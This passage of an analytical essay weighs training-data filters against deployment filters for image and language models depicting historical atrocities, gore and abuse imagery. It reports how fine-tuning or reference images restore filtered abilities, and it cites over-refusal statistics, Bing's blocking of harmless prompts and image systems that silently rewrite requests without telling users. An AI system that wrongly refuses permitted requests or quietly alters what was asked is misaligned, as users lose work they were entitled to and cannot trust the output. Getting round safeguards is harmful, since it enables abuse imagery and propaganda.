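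The filter may have caused some of version 2.0's unpopularity. In one Reddit comment that Kamachee and colleagues quote, a user says people abandoned the version because it could not generate NSFW content. In another, a user complains that it was also bad at celebrities and artists, which a filter for nudity doesn't obviously explain. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that changes in the models' design and the community's preferences may have contributed. The versions also differ in their text encoders.

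Their data on video models include a counterexample. Alibaba reported using NSFW scores to filter the training data for its Wan 2.1 model, but gave no details. Yet Wan 2.x accounted for 62 percent of the NSFW results, and 41 percent of the other results, in searches for ten open-weight video models on Civitai and an archive of the site. Either the filter was weak or users easily trained the model on the kind of content the filter had removed.

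Kamachee and colleagues argue that obstacles reduce harm even when determined people can get around them. They compare this with online piracy, citing research that legal sales rise by 11 to 14 percent when search engines remove links to pirated copies. Many people who make fake intimate images are teenagers with little technical skill, so having to fine-tune a model first may stop them. The argument is plausible for sexual images, although the Civitai counts are weaker evidence for it than they first appear, and none of those counts concerns violence.

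### A stronger result from language models

The best evidence that the effects of data filtering can last comes from language models. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on all the data and some on data without documents about dangerous biology. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a keyword list, about 8 percent of the main training set. A milder version sent some of the flagged documents to a classifier and kept those it classified as harmless.

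The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered model on questions about dangerous biology and about as well on everything else. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant scientific text. Even after 10,000 training steps, which took about 17 hours on two data-center processors, the models had not fully regained it. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. One of them, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, quickly stopped working even when the researchers fine-tuned on ordinary Wikipedia articles.

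Filtering can be expected to be less durable in image models for several reasons, first because the removed material is easier to replace. O'Brien and colleagues expect that an attacker would struggle to collect good text on dangerous biology, and their own dataset and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make. Photographs of the liberated camps, however, are available from public archives. In the experiment with filtered images of children, fine-tuning on only 1,000 pictures restored most of the lost ability.

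A user can also supply the missing information. The filtered language models answered well when O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt. The equivalent for an image model is a reference photograph, which many current systems accept.

How well filtering works also depends on what it removes. O'Brien and colleagues noticed that it works less well against toxic language than against scientific facts. They suggest that filtering can remove precise knowledge found in a small share of the documents, but not broad tendencies that don't depend on such knowledge. If something similar holds for images, a violence filter would remove a model's knowledge of a particular massacre more thoroughly than its ability to depict gore, which it can piece together from horror films, games and medical pictures. The filter's effect would then last longest on depictions of history,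 where it does the most damage, rather than on the gore that the developer most wants to block.

This is speculative, since depicting blood is an ability and not a tendency like toxicity, and O'Brien and colleagues studied only text. But it is consistent with the failed attempts to draw Sprigatito from written descriptions.

### What a deployment filter can take into account

Hao and colleagues point out that changing the training data can require new images, expensive filtering and retraining, while a developer can change filters on prompts and outputs fairly quickly. They also recommend setting those filters to suit how people will use the product. A children's drawing app and a tool for documentary makers could use the same model with different filter thresholds.

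A company could also give a museum or a history teacher access to scenes that it blocks for other users. O'Brien and colleagues propose something similar for closed language models. The provider would train the model without dangerous knowledge, then let trusted users connect it to a database that contains it. For images, the database could be an archive of photographs that the generator uses as references, though the pictures it produces would still be invented.

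A deployment filter that relies on the context of a request can still fail, because a user can lie about being a teacher. The filter also can't control what people do with an image afterward, so one made for a history lesson can end up on Facebook, presented as a real photograph.

### Current rules on gore and hate symbols

OpenAI set out its rules when it added image generation to GPT-4o in March 2025. It generally allows violence in artistic, creative or fictional pictures, but tries to prevent photorealistic, graphically violent ones "in certain contexts", which it does not list. Users may generate hate symbols in a critical, educational or neutral context if they don't clearly praise extremist agendas, so a picture of a Berlin street with swastika flags in 1936 should be acceptable. The violence filter is harder to predict. OpenAI admits that separating harmful gore from violence shown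 for educational or documentary purposes is difficult, and says it is now more permissive in such cases than it was with DALL-E.

The company applies stricter protections to users it believes are under 18. This is understandable, but many students who study the Holocaust are under 18.

Under OpenAI's general rules for its models, whether gore is allowed also depends on context. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, summarizes a version that prohibits only sexual content involving minors in every context and allows gore in appropriate ones. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a later version, forbids using its models to facilitate crimes against humanity, which is different from depicting them. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) prohibit using its services for "terrorism or violence", but a teacher could not tell from that phrase whether a picture of a historical attack is prohibited.

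Other companies set different limits. The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* describes xAI's Grok 3 as having almost no restrictions on images. But if a developer removed violent images before training, as Google did for Imagen 4, even a generous exception for education at deployment can't enable the model to depict scenes it never learned.

### False alarms and silent changes

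Deployment filters also block historical subjects by mistake. During its preview, Microsoft's Bing Image Creator rejected every prompt containing "Julius Caesar" or "Marcus Aurelius", including one for Caesar petting a cat. 404 Media's *Et Tu, Bing?* reports that the filter accepted "Caesar" alone, which produced pictures of a Roman leader. The filter blocked Hitler and Stalin but allowed Nero, Caligula, Genghis Khan and Vlad the Impaler. The reporter wondered whether the system associated Caesar's name with a famous painting of his assassination, but nobody outside Microsoft knew the reason.

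The block was absurd but easy to find. A user noticed it, a journalist tested other names, and Microsoft replied that it would adjust the system in response to feedback. The pictures for "Caesar" showed that the generator could draw him. If a training filter had removed most pictures of Caesar instead, users would have seen a generic Roman and might never have complained.

OpenAI has measured how often its filters for GPT-4o make such mistakes, using requests for violent, abusive or hateful pictures, some of which its rules allowed. The table gives the results for 1,266 examples based on human testers' work.

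| Safeguards in use | Avoided unsafe output | Did not refuse permitted requests |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and output filters | 91.4% | 91.7% |
| The same filters, with refusals by the chat model | 95.2% | 79.5% |

Adding the chat model's refusals blocked some additional unsafe pictures, but it raised the rate of wrongful refusals from 8.3 to 20.5 percent. On prompts from all categories that were meant to resemble ordinary use, wrongful refusals stayed below 1 percent. The higher figures are probably a better guide to requests for pictures of a massacre, because such requests are close to the line between acceptable and unsafe pictures that the testers were probing. These results are from early 2025, and OpenAI has changed its filters since.

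Deployment filters, like training filters, can treat groups unequally. Hao and colleagues set a hypothetical filter to block the 5 percent of their pictures that scored highest for sexual content. Among pictures from prompts that did not mention gender, it would have blocked 4.8 percent of those showing only women and 3.1 percent of those showing only men. A developer who finds such a gap at deployment can adjust the filter without retraining the generator.

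Deployment filters do not always fail visibly. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking" mode that reasons before it draws. OpenAI trained it to turn forbidden requests into safe ones. On prompts designed to provoke forbidden pictures, 22.0 percent of images in the standard mode broke the rules before filtering, compared with 6.7 percent in thinking mode. The user may get a picture with no sign that the system changed the request. For a historical scene, this suppression would produce the same sanitized result that a training filter can cause.

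The results for ChatGPT Images 2.5 suggest the same thing. When OpenAI tested the main version with prompts meant to produce forbidden sexual images, its filters visibly blocked 89.1 percent, and 10.4 percent led to a safe picture. For violence and gore, the filters blocked 16.3 percent, and 83.1 percent led to a safe picture. Some of the violent prompts may have been easier to answer with an acceptable picture. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the safe pictures left out what the user requested, and it gives no rate of wrongful refusals for this model.

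Deployment filters also depend on the company's willingness to use them. Kamachee and colleagues report that from late December 2025, people widely misused the image editor of xAI's Grok to create sexual images of real people without their consent, generating as many as 7,751 sexualized images in one hour. xAI had full control over the filters because Grok's weights were closed.

### Abuse imagery and historical violence

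Which filter is better depends on whether the content can have a legitimate use. Sexual images of children have none, so a developer loses nothing by deleting them from the training data, and in many countries the law requires it. But deleting them isn't enough, because a model trained on both images of children and adult sexual content may combine the two. Child safety organizations therefore recommend removing images of children from any dataset that includes adult sexual content, and Creţu and colleagues note that OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow these organizations' recommendations.

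Creţu and colleagues propose judging such a defense by the time it costs an attacker. The defense works if

*t*₁ + *t*₂ × *Q* ≥ *t*ₘₐₓ

Here *t*₁ is the time it takes to fine-tune the model, which is zero if the attacker only writes prompts. *t*₂ is the time it takes to generate and check one picture, and *Q* is the number of attempts needed for a good chance of success. The developer chooses *t*ₘₐₓ, the time the defense should hold, such as 20 years.

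In the experiment by Creţu and colleagues, *Q* was at most 12 attempts after filtering, which would take two minutes at 10 seconds per attempt. Fine-tuning usually takes less than an hour on a small graphics processor. The researchers conclude that current methods of filtering images of children out of training data give limited protection to closed models and none to open ones.

Creţu and colleagues' finding is compatible with Kamachee and colleagues' argument about obstacles. A determined attacker can succeed, but needing an hour of fine-tuning may well reduce the number of people who try. For abuse imagery, even a modest reduction is worthwhile, so developers have good reason to use both kinds of filter.

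Someone who wants to make propaganda about a massacre has a motive to fine-tune a model or find one that someone else has tuned, but a teacher who wants one picture for a lesson will probably give up, or use the sanitized picture without noticing the problem. The 430 attempts in the earlier example of a particular massacre would take the teacher about 72 minutes at 10 seconds each.

Deleting historical photographs prevents less harm than deleting abuse imagery. People can use a picture of the dead at Bergen-Belsen to inform or to mock, and a training filter removes it for both purposes. A model trained without it can still learn to depict gore from pictures the filter missed.

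The case for keeping historical photographs in the training data and controlling what users can generate at deployment is fairly strong for a closed product, because the company can check every request, loosen a rule that turns out to be too strict, and tell the user when it blocks something. The choice is harder for an open-weight model. Nobody can supervise the copies, so the developer has to decide before release whether the educational uses outweigh the gore and propaganda that some users will make. Narrower training filters would reduce this conflict but not remove it.

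### Whether anyone should generate atrocities

Some people, probably including the memorial sites that protested in January 2026, would disagree that an image generator should depict a massacre well. A generated photograph of a camp shows invented people in an invented scene, and the more convincing it is, the more easily it can be mistaken for a real one.

*Shall androids dream of genocides?* (Makhortykh, Zucker and colleagues, 2023) describes how generated pictures of genocide could do harm. A forger could copy the look of an authentic photograph but leave out an important detail or replace the perpetrators' faces. Others could glorify the killers or make sexualized pictures of victims such as Anne Frank. Many surviving photographs show newly arrived prisoners or people being tortured or murdered, who never agreed to have their pictures used to make new images.

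In the same article, Makhortykh and colleagues argue against blocking all prompts about atrocities, as they say Bing Image Creator did. They accept that a complete ban can be the safe option, but worry that it could contribute to erasing the memory of past suffering and push people towards models in fringe environments such as the dark web. They give the example of human rights groups that collect evidence of war crimes. If developers remove that evidence from training data, AI systems will be less able to show the crimes. Social media companies have already deleted such evidence under their rules on offensive content before anyone could use it against the perpetrators.

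They also see possible benefits. Survivors could use an image generator to help tell their stories. A digital memorial could use generated pictures where no photographs exist, or where real ones would endanger victims or their relatives. Communities whose history a government suppresses could make their own images of it, unless that government controls the model.

The evidence for the harms is now stronger than the evidence for the benefits. When Makhortykh and colleagues wrote in 2023, both were largely predictions. Since then, social media accounts have spread invented camp scenes for advertising money, while most of the benefits are still proposals. Generating images is probably easiest to justify when nobody could mistake the result for a photograph, such as a drawing made with a survivor and labelled as such. OpenAI's rules are stricter about photorealistic gore than about artistic violence,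 so they can allow such drawings.

People who oppose synthetic images of atrocities have little reason to favor data filtering alone. A model trained without photographs of the camps still produces images of them when prompted, and it may draw healthy prisoners in clean uniforms. That image would be both fabricated and misleading. Only a deployment filter can prevent the image altogether, by refusing the request and ideally linking to an archive. Users can remove that filter from a downloaded model, and data filtering then affects only whether the fabricated photograph shows the dead.
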